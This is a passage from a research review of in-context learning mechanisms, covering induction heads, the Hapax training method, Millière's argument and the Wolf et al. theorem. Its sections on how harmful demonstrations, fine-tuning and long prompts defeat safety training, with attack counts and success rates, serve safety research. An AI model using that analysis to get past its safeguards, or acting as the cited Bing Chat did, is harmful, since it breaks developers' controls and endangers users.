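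Hapax didn't learn these tasks later than the ordinary model. If the abilities had to grow out of strong copying, it should have learned them later or done badly on most of them. In two further pairs of training runs, when the demonstrations didn't contain the answer, both kinds of model scored below 3% until about step 3,000, then improved together. By then the ordinary models had gone through a phase change that the Hapax models never had.

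Function-vector heads also formed in the Hapax model, and disabling them lowered abstractive accuracy more than disabling the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. This weakens the idea that function-vector heads have to start as strong induction heads. Disabling the two strongest previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero in the ordinary model but lowered it less in Hapax. Ordinary training may link copying and abstractive in-context learning more closely than either requires.

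When the answer was kept out of the demonstrations, Hapax appeared clearly better, with higher accuracy on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a significant difference. Şahin and colleagues took this to mean that the ordinary model got part of its usual score by copying labels. That is very likely true of some tasks, such as one that asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four possible answers. The ordinary model's accuracy on that task fell from 23.9% to zero.

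But the comparison probably makes Hapax look better than it is. Its training favours avoiding tokens that have already followed the current one, and in this version of the test every earlier answer is wrong. The problem is clearest with film reviews, which have two possible labels. If the right label is "positive", all five demonstrations must be labelled "negative", so a model could score 100% by always giving the label that doesn't appear in them. The 2.8-billion-parameter Hapax model scored 86.7% on these prompts but only 28.8% on the usual ones. A model that was really judging the reviews should have done well on both.

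Word-form and translation tasks are fairer tests, because their answers rarely appear in the demonstrations anyway, so keeping them out changes almost nothing. Hapax did better on both. Its lower tendency to repeat earlier answers may have helped a little here too, by ruling out some wrong ones, but that alone can't produce the right plural or English word.

The model also has to be learning from the demonstrations and not just recalling facts. Accuracy on most tasks was higher with five demonstrations than with one, which suggests that the model was learning from them. A comparison with no demonstrations would measure the full benefit more directly.

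The larger models gave similar results. With the usual demonstrations, Hapax averaged 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0%. When the demonstrations excluded the answer, Hapax averaged 30.3% and the ordinary model 18.4%, though part of that gap probably again comes from Hapax's lower tendency to repeat earlier text.

The stricter variant did much worse, averaging 10.9% with the usual demonstrations and 12.8% with the answer kept out. It still named capitals about as well as the ordinary model (29.1% against 29.6%), and it was better at translation, at 7.9%. Şahin and colleagues suggested that its similarity rule removed many related words in the same language but seldom matched words across languages, leaving more of the training signal for translation. Losing more than half of the training signal could explain much of the drop on other tasks, but it is hard to tell how much came from the loss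 of copying because there was no randomly masked model at that level for comparison.

### What token-loss difference measures

In the two further runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference peaked at about 0.45 at step 1,600 and then settled at about 0.42. The Hapax models' difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then fell steadily below it. If token-loss difference were a general measure of in-context learning, these scores would mean that the Hapax models were getting worse at it the whole time they were learning to do abstractive tasks.

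A better explanation is that later parts of a text contain more tokens that a model can copy. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on copyable tokens and 3.5 on all others, wherever they occur. If 10% of tokens are copyable at position 50 and 30% at position 500, the average loss falls from 3.25 to 2.75. The token-loss difference is 0.5, although the model is no better at predicting either kind of token later in the text. If the model instead avoids copying and has a loss of 5 on copyable tokens, its average loss rises from 3.65 to 3.95, and its token-loss difference is −0.3.

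Şahin and colleagues checked this by recalculating the score using only texts where neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed an earlier pair. The ordinary model's score then rose gradually, without a sudden jump, and did not differ significantly from Hapax's. They concluded that the jump marks the start of copying and gives little information about when abstractive learning develops.

The recalculated score isn't neutral either, because it uses the kind of token that Hapax was trained on and that an ordinary model's copying gets wrong. It does not show that the two models use context equally well in general. However, the disappearance of the jump in the ordinary model is strong evidence about where the jump came from. Olsson and colleagues could still be right that induction heads cause most of the jump in small models, but it no longer follows that induction heads explain how models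 learn tasks from demonstrations.

### What the model lost

Compared with the ordinary model, Hapax did worst on extractive tasks. Of the 28 tested, it did statistically significantly worse on 23 and better on one. Its accuracy at picking the first of three words was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model and 33% for choosing one of the three at random. Its accuracy at finding a person's name in a sentence was 19.9%, compared with 72.0% for the ordinary model. The larger Hapax model did worse than its ordinary counterpart on all 28 tasks.

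Hapax also became worse at continuing repeated passages from Wikipedia. Its accuracy rose at first, then declined as training continued. The early gain came from better knowledge of English, since accuracy rose just as much when the passage appeared only once.

The higher loss reflects the same problem. A loss of 3.76 instead of 2.67 means the geometric mean probability of the correct token was about a third as high. A model that tends not to repeat names and terms would work poorly with long documents.

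The damage extends to the three passage tasks, whose answers a model is supposed to work out for itself. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 17.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. Hapax must often have answered with something other than either label.

One benefit was that Hapax continued short texts more fluently than the ordinary model, which soon started repeating itself. An AI judge rated 84% of the ordinary model's continuations as not fluent. The test covered only 100 samples, so it is a rough indication, but it suggests that some copying in small models is a defect.

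### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that models can learn some abstractive tasks with much weaker copying than usual, but not that they could do so without any copying. The Hapax model kept one strong prefix-matching head and about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on random text, and a small amount of induction might be enough to support the abstractive tasks. The stricter variant's score on capitals is evidence against this, since it could barely copy at all, but it did poorly on other tasks, so some doubt remains.

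The models were also small and weak. Their accuracy averaged about 20% over 34 tasks, and on some, such as translating from Polish, both billion-parameter models were right only about 2% of the time. The results therefore don't show what would happen in a model that did most of the tasks well. The main comparison used one random seed. Two further runs used different hardware and numerical precision, so they are less exact replications, but they also show that the pattern holds under such changes.

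Training of the billion-parameter Hapax model was also short, ending at step 19,900. Function-vector heads in the Pythia models kept strengthening long after that point, so the experiment could have missed a later effect of weak copying.

The result might also depend on the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* traced the 12 strongest induction heads in a model that gained layers during training by duplicating existing ones. Ten of them descended from two heads that had formed before the first duplication. That model's few-shot accuracy depended more on induction heads than an ordinary transformer's did, so withholding the reward for copying might reduce that accuracy more.

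### Harmful demonstrations

Şahin and colleagues did not test their models on harmful demonstrations, so their results give only indirect evidence about separation.

If the demonstrations contained false labels from a small set, Hapax would probably copy them less often than the ordinary model. But it also did much worse when the labels on film reviews were correct. If Hapax avoids demonstrated labels whether they are true or false, its training has not separated harmful learning from useful learning.

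There is even less reason to expect protection when the harmful answer is new, such as the next wrong capital in a series or the reply to another dangerous request. Producing a new answer is an abstractive task, and Hapax largely preserved the model's ability to do such tasks.

The researchers have released their model weights, so others could test the first case fairly easily. They could give both models correct and false demonstrations of the same tasks and vary whether the false answer to the final question appears in the prompt. Testing the second case would require further training, because these models never learned to refuse requests.

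## Copying exact words and copying meaning

Hapax withheld the reward for repeating exact tokens, but a model can also copy an earlier word's meaning and express it in different tokens, as in translation. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that largely separate sets of heads do the two kinds of copying. Developers might therefore be able to weaken one kind and keep the other, which would help if a harm depended on only one.

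### One word, two routes

The induction heads described so far, which copy the next token, are called token induction heads. Concept induction heads copy a whole word or name, even one that takes up several tokens. They attend to its last token, because by that point the model has usually combined the pieces into a representation of the whole word.

Suppose a model has read the phrase "the false azure in the windowpane" and is now repeating it. It has just written the second "the". The tokenizer splits the next word, "windowpane", into three tokens, "window", "p" and "ane".

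On the token route, a head attends to the earlier "window" and makes that token more likely. Over the next two steps, it does the same for "p" and then "ane". The process copies nonsense text equally well.

On the concept route, a head attends to the earlier "ane", where the model has stored the meaning of the whole word. The head copies that meaning to the current position, and later layers turn it into tokens, starting with "window". If the prompt asks for a French translation, those layers can produce "vitre" instead.

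Feucht and colleagues compare the two routes to reading aloud by sounding out the letters and by recognising the whole word. People with deep dyslexia, who can no longer sound out the letters, may read "canary" as "parrot".

### Finding the two kinds of head

To find concept induction heads, the researchers used names and words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). The prompt had random tokens followed by "waxwing" on the first line, and the same random tokens followed by "w" on the second. The correct next token was "ax". In a second version of the prompt, they replaced the whole first line with other random tokens, so "waxwing" no longer appeared.

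They then ran the model on the second version, but inserted one head's output from the first version at the position just before the final "w". A head that copies only the next token would contribute "w", which the prompt already contains. If the insertion makes "ax" more likely, the head has probably copied the whole word. Its score is

concept copying score = average of [P(c₂ | output inserted) − P(c₂ | nothing inserted)]

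where c₂ is the word's second token and the average is over 1,024 names. For the token copying score, the researchers used random tokens in place of the name and measured the probability of the first one.

Single heads had tiny effects. The highest concept copying score in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was 0.0011, about ten times the second highest. A head could also get a positive score by copying several arbitrary tokens at once, so the researchers measured how much each head raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence. The largest effects were at most a third as large as for names.

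Attention patterns supported the distinction. The top concept heads tended to attend to the end of a name, and the top token heads to the next token. The two groups overlapped little, and a head's scores for concept copying and token copying were either unrelated or negatively related. However, some heads did both kinds of copying, and in OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads had scored high for token copying earlier in training.

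### What each route is needed for

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary text. In the main task, the prompt listed ten foreign words followed by the English translations of the first nine, and the model had to translate the tenth. In other versions, it had to give synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies. Each task had 1,024 prompts. The table summarises the results for Llama 2.

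| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Large drop |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalising English words | Little change | Little change |

Disabling about 80 concept heads, out of the model's 1,024 heads, produced the largest difference between performance on translation and on copying random tokens. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because each route can do this on its own.

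The split was less distinct in other models. Disabling concept heads in OLMo-2-7B also made it worse at copying random tokens. Disabling token heads in Pythia 6.9B also made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms. The researchers had no good explanation, but suggested that the two routes might not have fully separated in Pythia because it had trained on far less text (0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the others). Even in Llama 2, the separation was weaker for words that are a single token. This matters for harmful demonstrations because labels such as "true" and "false" are often single tokens.

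When asked to copy a sentence it had seen twice, the intact Llama 2 model repeated it word for word. With its top 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased the sentence, changing "in many cases" to "many times", moving a phrase and leaving out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B similarly rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that did the same thing.

These are individual examples, and the researchers chose to disable 32 heads because that number produced paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8B produced correct rewritten code. Pythia's version of the sentence made a different claim when 32 heads were disabled, but was an almost exact copy when 16 were disabled.

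A further experiment tested whether concept heads carry meaning independently of language. The researchers took these heads' outputs as Llama 2 translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them as it translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian, though this did not work for every set of languages. Translation therefore seems to need concept heads to supply the meaning and function-vector heads to supply the task, although the top concept head in each Llama model was also its top function-vector head.

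The heads' weights also provide evidence. A common test of whether vectors capture meaning is whether Athens − Greece + China gives something close to Beijing. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found that Llama 2's internal vectors passed such tests 47% of the time unmodified and 80% of the time after a transformation based on the concept heads' weights. A transformation based on the token heads' weights instead emphasized spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing.

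### Runaway repetition

Weakening the token route might reduce harms that lie in exact repetition. The clearest candidate is the runaway loop, in which a model writes the same words over and over. Induction could easily sustain a loop, since every repetition adds another earlier passage to copy. But according to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), it is still unsettled whether loops come mainly from the training text or from the trained network. Earlier researchers trained GPT-2 on texts with different amounts of repetition and found that repetition in the training text correlated strongly with repetition in the output.

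*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* gives the best evidence of an intervention's side effects. The researchers took 100 texts in which Llama-3.1-8B began repeating itself, and disabled components at the point where the repetition started. Disabling the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetition. Disabling more of them brought back some of the repetition, and disabling random heads also reduced it somewhat.

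The cost was severe. With ten demonstrations, disabling the top 3% of induction heads reduced the share of patterned letter strings that the model labelled correctly by 75 to 77 percentage points. On pairs of words from fixed categories, the drop was 53 to 63 points. (The improvement from disabling three heads, mentioned earlier, was on strings without a pattern, not on strings with one.)

The same researchers had more success with neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs. They looked for neurons that were more active in the 30 tokens after a loop began than in the 30 before. Disabling 250 of these in the last fifth of the layers reduced repetition by up to 40%, but lowered scores on the patterned inputs by 38 to 68 points. Disabling 250 in the middle layers also reduced repetition and lowered those scores by only 2 to 7 points. Disabling the middle neurons reduced translation quality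 by less than one point on a standard 100-point scale, compared with about 4 to 12 points for the late ones.

This was a modest success at separating unwanted repetition from useful in-context learning, achieved by leaving the induction heads unchanged. The tests did not cover long documents or exact copying of unfamiliar strings, where damage would be most likely.

Another approach is to weaken induction heads without disabling them. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argued that these heads come to dominate a model's predictions during a loop. They reduced the heads' outputs in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reported that this stopped the loops while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 2.21 to 2.25. They also found that reducing the outputs too much harmed in-context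 learning. But Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025, so these numbers deserve little weight.

*LoopGuard* (2026) also links loops to attention. In its examples, several heads kept attending to a short repeated passage at the end of the text. Its remedy changes the model's stored keys and values for earlier tokens, but not the heads.

One fix may not work for every loop, because similar loops can have different causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences and had it always choose the most likely next token. About 82% of the openings led to repetition. The researchers then started the same loops by putting the repeated passage in the prompt twice.

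Some heads favoured continuing the loop in both cases, and others in only one. After ordinary text, the shared heads reached their full effect only at the second repetition, when there was enough repeated text to copy. Mahaut and Franzon suggested that a loop can begin for some other reason and then set off in-context copying. They measured what each head's output favoured but did not disable any, so this explanation still needs a causal test. If it is right, weakening token heads might stop a loop from continuing but not from starting.

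Loops can also begin with a repeated idea. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave 700 arithmetic and logic problems, chosen to provoke loops, to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looped on 62% of them, compared with about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. In some loops the model repeated digits, and in others it repeated whole statements. Before it repeated statements word for word, it often restated the same ideas in different words.

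Disabling token heads would probably not help with that earlier stage, and a model that paraphrased itself indefinitely would be just as stuck. Duan and colleagues instead monitored the model's internal state for a shift that tends to precede these loops, so that a developer could intervene before the exact repetition starts.

### Benign uses of exact copying

Weakening the token route would also damage work that requires exact copying. A program can fail if the model changes one letter of a variable name, and a quotation is inaccurate if the model paraphrases it. Order numbers, file paths and web addresses have no synonyms, so the concept route can't easily replace the token route for them. They resemble the random strings that Llama 2 could no longer copy without its token heads. The model might still reproduce familiar names, since concept heads can copy them, but it would be more likely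 to get an unusual surname wrong.

Copying exact words can also be harmful. For example, a model might reveal a password from a confidential part of its prompt. Disabling token heads could make that less likely, but it could also stop the model from copying an order number that the user needs. Both tasks involve the same operation on similar strings, but they differ in who should see the result.

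### Harm that lies in meaning

Most harmful demonstrations don't depend on exact wording. If a prompt contains a transcript in which an assistant advises someone to skip a safety check, a model without its token heads could still give the same advice in other words. Removing the heads would then look successful if researchers measured only exact overlap. Feucht and colleagues did not test harmful demonstrations, but their paraphrasing results make this outcome likely.

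Disabling concept heads instead would damage translation and other useful tasks that depend on meaning. It might also fail to separate good and bad influences within the concept route, as a study of pronouns illustrates. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts that referred to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". The models had to choose the technician's pronoun in a later sentence.

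A model could correctly use "they", repeat the more recent "she", or follow a stereotype and use "he". Across ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, a combination of these three tendencies accounted for 91 to 99.5% of the answers. Repeating the recent pronoun relied on a token-level route spread across the model. Using the correct pronoun and following the stereotype both relied on a more localised concept-level route, which carried the occupation and its pronoun as a unit. Disabling that route to remove the stereotype would probably also make the model worse at using the pronoun given in the text.

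## The argument that useful and harmful in-context learning are one ability

If a harmful demonstration works through its meaning, a model may process it in the same way as a useful one. The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that this makes the harm very hard to remove. The paper is about prompts that get a model to break the rules its developers trained it to follow. It explains their success by in-context learning in general, without relying on any particular attention heads. As numbered premises, the argument is:

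1. Language models are useful because they adapt to whatever the prompt specifies.
2. Safety training changes how a model tends to behave but doesn't erase the harmful abilities underneath.
3. Context can shift the behaviour back, through the same process that makes the model adaptable.
4. Developers can't reliably block that process for harmful content without weakening it for useful content.

If all four premises are true, developers can't fix the weakness without making models much less useful. Millière leaves the fourth premise mostly implicit and states the conclusion more cautiously, calling the problem "inherently challenging". He allows that larger models might avoid it but finds no good evidence that they will.

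For the second premise, Millière cites an experiment in which further training on only 100 harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and the model then broke the rules in more than 99% of new tests. So few examples could hardly have taught the model everything it needed to do this, so it probably still had the abilities after safety training. For the third premise, Millière cites evidence that a few demonstrations of harmful answers can lead a model to answer a new harmful request, and adds that longer context windows leave room for more demonstrations.

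### In-context learning as gradient descent

Millière also draws on a theory that in-context learning resembles gradient descent, the method developers use to train models. Gradient descent measures a model's error on some examples and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. According to the theory, a transformer does something similar while it reads a prompt. Its stored weights stay the same, but the demonstrations act like a small training set. If reading demonstrations resembles temporary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on 100 examples can undo safety training, then demonstrations should be able to undo it too.

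The simplest case shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose a model predicts a number by multiplying its input by a weight w, which starts at 0. After one step of gradient descent on N demonstrations, its prediction for a new input x is

prediction = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × x)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of each demonstration and η is the step size. An attention head can compute the same sum. The outputs yᵢ are the values, the inputs xᵢ are the keys, and the new input is the query. The head only has to skip the softmax.

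For example, with the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct. The head has in effect learned to double its input without any change to its weights.

*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises later findings on transformers trained on linear regression, the task of fitting a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. In one theoretical setting, the best possible transformer carries out a single step of gradient descent, and stacked attention layers can carry out one step each. Millière relied partly on a paper that extended this work to transformers that predict the next item in a sequence. That paper described the process as mesa-optimization, meaning that training produces a model that runs its own optimisation process. Millière acknowledged that the simplifying assumptions might not hold for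 real language models.

### How well the comparison has held up

A transformer that can do gradient descent may still learn in context differently after ordinary training. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that earlier researchers had either trained their transformers on the same kind of task they later tested, or had set the weights by hand. In one hand-built design, scaled to the size of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would have to be zero. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The design's weights must also encode the number of demonstrations.

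The order of the demonstrations provides a more direct test. Gradient descent that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order. LLaMA's predictions changed when the researchers reordered eight demonstrations of a news-classification task, so its in-context learning can't be equivalent to that form of gradient descent. This argument alone doesn't rule out versions that process one example at a time, because their results depend on order. In-context learning and fine-tuning also changed LLaMA's output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

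Later work has not established it. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaves like gradient descent on the same examples, but also like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the most similar examples. The latter is closer to what an induction head does. *Learning without training* (2025) points to evidence that random labels in the demonstrations often do little harm to accuracy, which suggests that a prompt may mainly retrieve abilities the model already has. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) tries to make training updates act more like prompts, which there would be little reason to do if ordinary updates already had the same effect.

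So the theory has good support for small transformers on regression tasks, but is unproven for language models. The third premise doesn't depend on the theory, since researchers can observe directly that demonstrations change behaviour. The idea that demonstrations mainly retrieve existing abilities fits the second premise at least as well.

Even if the theory were true, it would not establish the fourth premise. The regression result concerns preconditioned gradient descent, which can take larger steps in some directions than in others. With a step size of 0.4 for one feature of the input and 0.001 for another, a model would learn quickly about the first and hardly at all about the second. A single learning process can therefore respond very differently to different content. This does not show whether training can make a language model learn slowly from harmful content.

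### A theorem about a small ill-behaved component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a related result under explicit assumptions. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and treat the model as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a whole text. P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. The theorem makes three assumptions:

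- The weight α is greater than zero, however small.
- The ill-behaved component behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
- The components remain distinguishable. When the ill-behaved component writes a text, each new sentence is more probable under that component than under the other. The natural logarithm of the ratio averages more than β.

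Under these assumptions, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved component. To bring the average score of the next sentence to within ε of γ, the prompt needs at most

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences. If α is one in ten billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.01, this comes to about three sentences. Making the ill-behaved component ten times rarer adds only about a quarter of a sentence. Having the model write 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds about 0.7.

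Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using agreeableness and opposition to immigration as the behaviours. Nobody can extract a model's components, so they used a copy trained to show the bad behaviour as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. On agreeableness, the chat model came to resemble the stand-in after about three of the stand-in's sentences, roughly as the theory predicted.

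Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the same model before safety training. Training on human feedback might therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out. If α fell from one in a thousand to one in ten billion while β rose from 2 to 10, the number of sentences needed to give the two components about equal weight would fall from 3.5 to 2.3. The researchers left this effect of training as a conjecture, and the evidence for it comes from two fairly mild attitudes in one family of models.

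### The starting point and the rate

The theorem is an application of Bayes' rule. A prompt doesn't alter either component, but it changes how much weight each one gets. If every demonstration is equally strong evidence, then

odds after n demonstrations = odds before × rⁿ

Here the odds are for the ill-behaved component against the well-behaved one. The likelihood ratio, r, is how many times more probable a demonstration is under the ill-behaved component than under the well-behaved one, so log r corresponds to β. The table shows the number of demonstrations needed to reach even odds.

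| Prior probability of the ill-behaved component | Likelihood ratio per demonstration | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2 | 20 |
| One in a billion | 2 | 30 |
| One in a million | 1.1 | About 145 |
| One in a million | 1 | Never reaches even odds |

Safety training that makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer at the start raises the number of demonstrations needed from 20 to 30. This helps a lot with ordinary requests, but little against a prompt with room for hundreds of demonstrations. Reducing the ratio from 2 to 1.1 multiplies the number needed by about seven. At a ratio of 1, the demonstrations are not evidence for either component, so adding more has no effect.

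The change can also come late. With a prior of one in a million and a ratio of 2, the probability of the ill-behaved component is 0.1% after ten demonstrations, 3% after 15, 51% after 20 and 97% after 25. A safety test that stopped at ten would reveal almost nothing wrong. Researchers therefore need to measure both the starting point and the rate, as some later experiments on fine-tuning do.

### What the theorem leaves out

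Any model's output can be written as a mixture. The theorem's strong assumptions are that one component stays bad whatever the prompt contains, and that evidence for that component keeps accumulating. A small chance of bad behaviour is not enough to make a model vulnerable. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and write a bad sentence at random, once in a million times. No prompt can make its bad behaviour more likely, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no component that always behaves badly.

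A model may also switch between ways of writing. A novel can quote a criminal at length and then return to its narrator, and a model trained on novels has to predict the change. If the model has at least a 30% chance of returning to good behaviour before each answer, no number of demonstrations can raise the probability of a bad answer above 70%. A two-component mixture has no such switches, because one component generates the whole text.

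The theorem also doesn't cover a model that learns to discount some of the evidence. Suppose each demonstration has a ratio of 2, but the model gives each new one half the weight of the one before. The weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on always add up to less than 2, so the odds grow by less than a factor of four. From a prior of one in a million, the ill-behaved component would stay below about four in a million, however long the prompt. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their bound changes if the difference between the components shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

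A model that discounted all demonstrations in this way would be bad at learning useful tasks from many examples. But each ratio compares particular components, and the mathematics doesn't require the ratios for useful tasks and for bad behaviour to change together. For example, a demonstration of English-to-French translation could make "this is a translation task" a hundred times more likely relative to other tasks and leave the odds of bad behaviour unchanged.

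Training could lower the harmful ratio by changing what the well-behaved component predicts. A harmful transcript is strong evidence of more harm to come if such transcripts usually lead to more harm in the training text, but it becomes weaker evidence if the model is also trained on many harmful transcripts followed by good answers. This is one reason to think fine-tuning could change the rate as well as the starting point.

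### Does one ability mean one response?

The first three premises of Millière's argument are empirical, and the evidence for them is fairly good, though it varies by model. The first needs some qualification because, as Millière notes, models trained to follow instructions often need no demonstrations for familiar tasks. Weakening their response to demonstrations might therefore reduce their usefulness less than weakening their response to instructions. The second premise describes the training methods of 2023 and doesn't rule out better ones. Separation also doesn't require erasing any ability, since a model could still be able to write a false answer without being made more likely to do so by twenty false answers in its context.

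The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument. Harmful and useful demonstrations may both act through a general ability to infer a task from examples, but a model can still respond to them differently, because its response also depends on what it learned about each kind of content in training. Anwar and colleagues describe evidence that larger models are more likely to follow a prompt that conflicts with what they learned in training, and that instruction tuning reduces this tendency. So training can already change how strongly a model responds to its context.

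The earlier results on attention heads and on Hapax are also evidence against a single ability, but they separate exact copying from inferring what the task is and do not separate harmful content from useful content.

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, puts more weight on a different explanation, that safety training teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless but not how to reason about conflicts between these norms. An attacker can exploit this by making helpfulness seem more important than avoiding harm. The 2023 paper had treated such conflicts as an additional factor. If these conflicts are the main problem, models need to reason better about requests, which might not require losing any in-context learning ability.

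The later paper discusses an early test of that remedy, in which OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason about written safety rules before answering. The training reduced both harmful answers and mistaken refusals of legitimate requests, which is evidence against a strict trade-off between safety and usefulness. But o1 still failed to resist 28% of attacks on one benchmark when testers used the most effective techniques. Millière also found that DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model, could give a harmful answer even after its reasoning included a safety concern.

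These results show why the standard of success matters. If separation means reducing harmful imitation, it can succeed even if some attacks still work, but Millière is concerned with attackers who can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 5,000. Researchers could therefore show that the fourth premise is false for ordinary use without making a model secure against a determined attacker.

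### Safety measures that use the same ability

In-context learning also makes models safer. Developers can use a system prompt to tell a model what to refuse, how to handle sensitive subjects and which rules apply in a particular product, and this works because the model adapts to text in its context. Millière gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat, which told a journalist in 2023 that it was in love with him and had a desire for destruction. Microsoft added new instructions to the system prompt, and the chatbot's behaviour became much more acceptable without any retraining.

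In the Bayesian picture, good text in the prompt has a likelihood ratio below 1, so a safety instruction with a ratio of ½ cancels one harmful demonstration with a ratio of 2. Wolf and colleagues proved that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, the harmful text needed to overcome a fixed safety prompt grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Their estimates for Llama 2 imply that a ten-sentence safety prompt would add about 15 sentences to the bound, plus smaller terms. In the experiment, the default safety prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence.

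A model's own refusals help in the same way, because refusing a bad request early in a conversation adds the refusal to the context and makes later refusals more likely. Wolf and colleagues found that an attacker therefore needs more text in a conversation than in a single prompt for their theorem to guarantee success.

Setting every likelihood ratio to 1 would remove these protections along with the harmful influence. Developers would have to retrain a released model to correct it, change a rule or give a customer different rules. In-context learning therefore contributes to safety as well as to usefulness and risk. Tests of any method for weakening harmful imitation should check whether the model still follows its system prompt and still learns useful tasks.

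### Open questions since 2024

In a 2024 survey, Anwar et al. asked whether in-context learning could be made safer, citing Millière and Wolf et al. The survey lists several questions that the argument depends on, and researchers have made uneven progress on them.

One question is whether in-context learning is a set of learned pattern-matching rules or a form of optimisation. Work on induction heads and function vectors has explained in much more detail how models do some tasks, and suggests that they use several mechanisms. It has not shown which learning algorithm, if any, describes the whole ability. Even for linear regression, researchers disagree about whether transformers use gradient descent or a faster method that also takes the curvature of the error into account.

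Progress has been clearer on whether developers can adjust the strength of in-context learning. Anwar and colleagues suggested that understanding how training choices affect it might give them a way to do this. Hapax is an example, though only for copying and only in small models.

The survey also found mixed evidence on whether trade-offs between safety and performance are fundamental. Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model partly on feedback from another model guided by written principles, had improved both safety and performance compared with ordinary training on human feedback. Both also improved in the later o1 results, but those results come from particular methods and benchmarks and can't show how far such gains could go.

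There has been less progress on the theory. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the limits of alignment methods as still largely unaddressed. It derives a limit on what any training method can achieve, given a particular starting model and a particular measure of good behaviour. That could show how close current methods come to the best possible result on that measure. It would take a different kind of theorem to show whether a model must learn from harmful demonstrations as readily as from useful ones.

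## Removing the heads that copy false demonstrations

Researchers can test the fourth premise of Millière's argument directly. If nobody can block harmful in-context learning without weakening the useful kind, then disabling the heads that copy harmful demonstrations should also damage learning from good ones. Two studies of such heads seem to conflict. In one, disabling five heads made a model copy wrong labels less and only slightly reduced its accuracy when the demonstrations were labeled correctly. The other found heads that pick up a false arithmetic rule from the prompt but also help with legitimate tasks.

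### Demonstrations with swapped labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, three of them instruction-tuned. They gave the models up to 40 demonstrations of ordinary classification tasks, such as judging the tone of a film review or the topic of a news story. They labeled every demonstration correctly in some prompts and swapped the labels by a fixed rule in others, so that every sports story might be labeled "Business". They used 14 datasets, plus a toy one in which the model sorts words like "onions" and "hockey" into vegetables, sports and animals.

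After 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was on average 28 percentage points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones, and 15 points lower with random labels. The model followed the swap to some extent, rather than only being confused by it. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the wrong label that the swap assigned about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as after none.

These accuracies adjust for a model's general preference for one label. On a two-label task, an answer counts as right if the model gives the correct label a higher probability than that label's median over the whole dataset. If the median for "positive" is 0.8, a positive review for which the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 counts as an error, even though the model would have written "positive".

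### Reading predictions from the middle of a model

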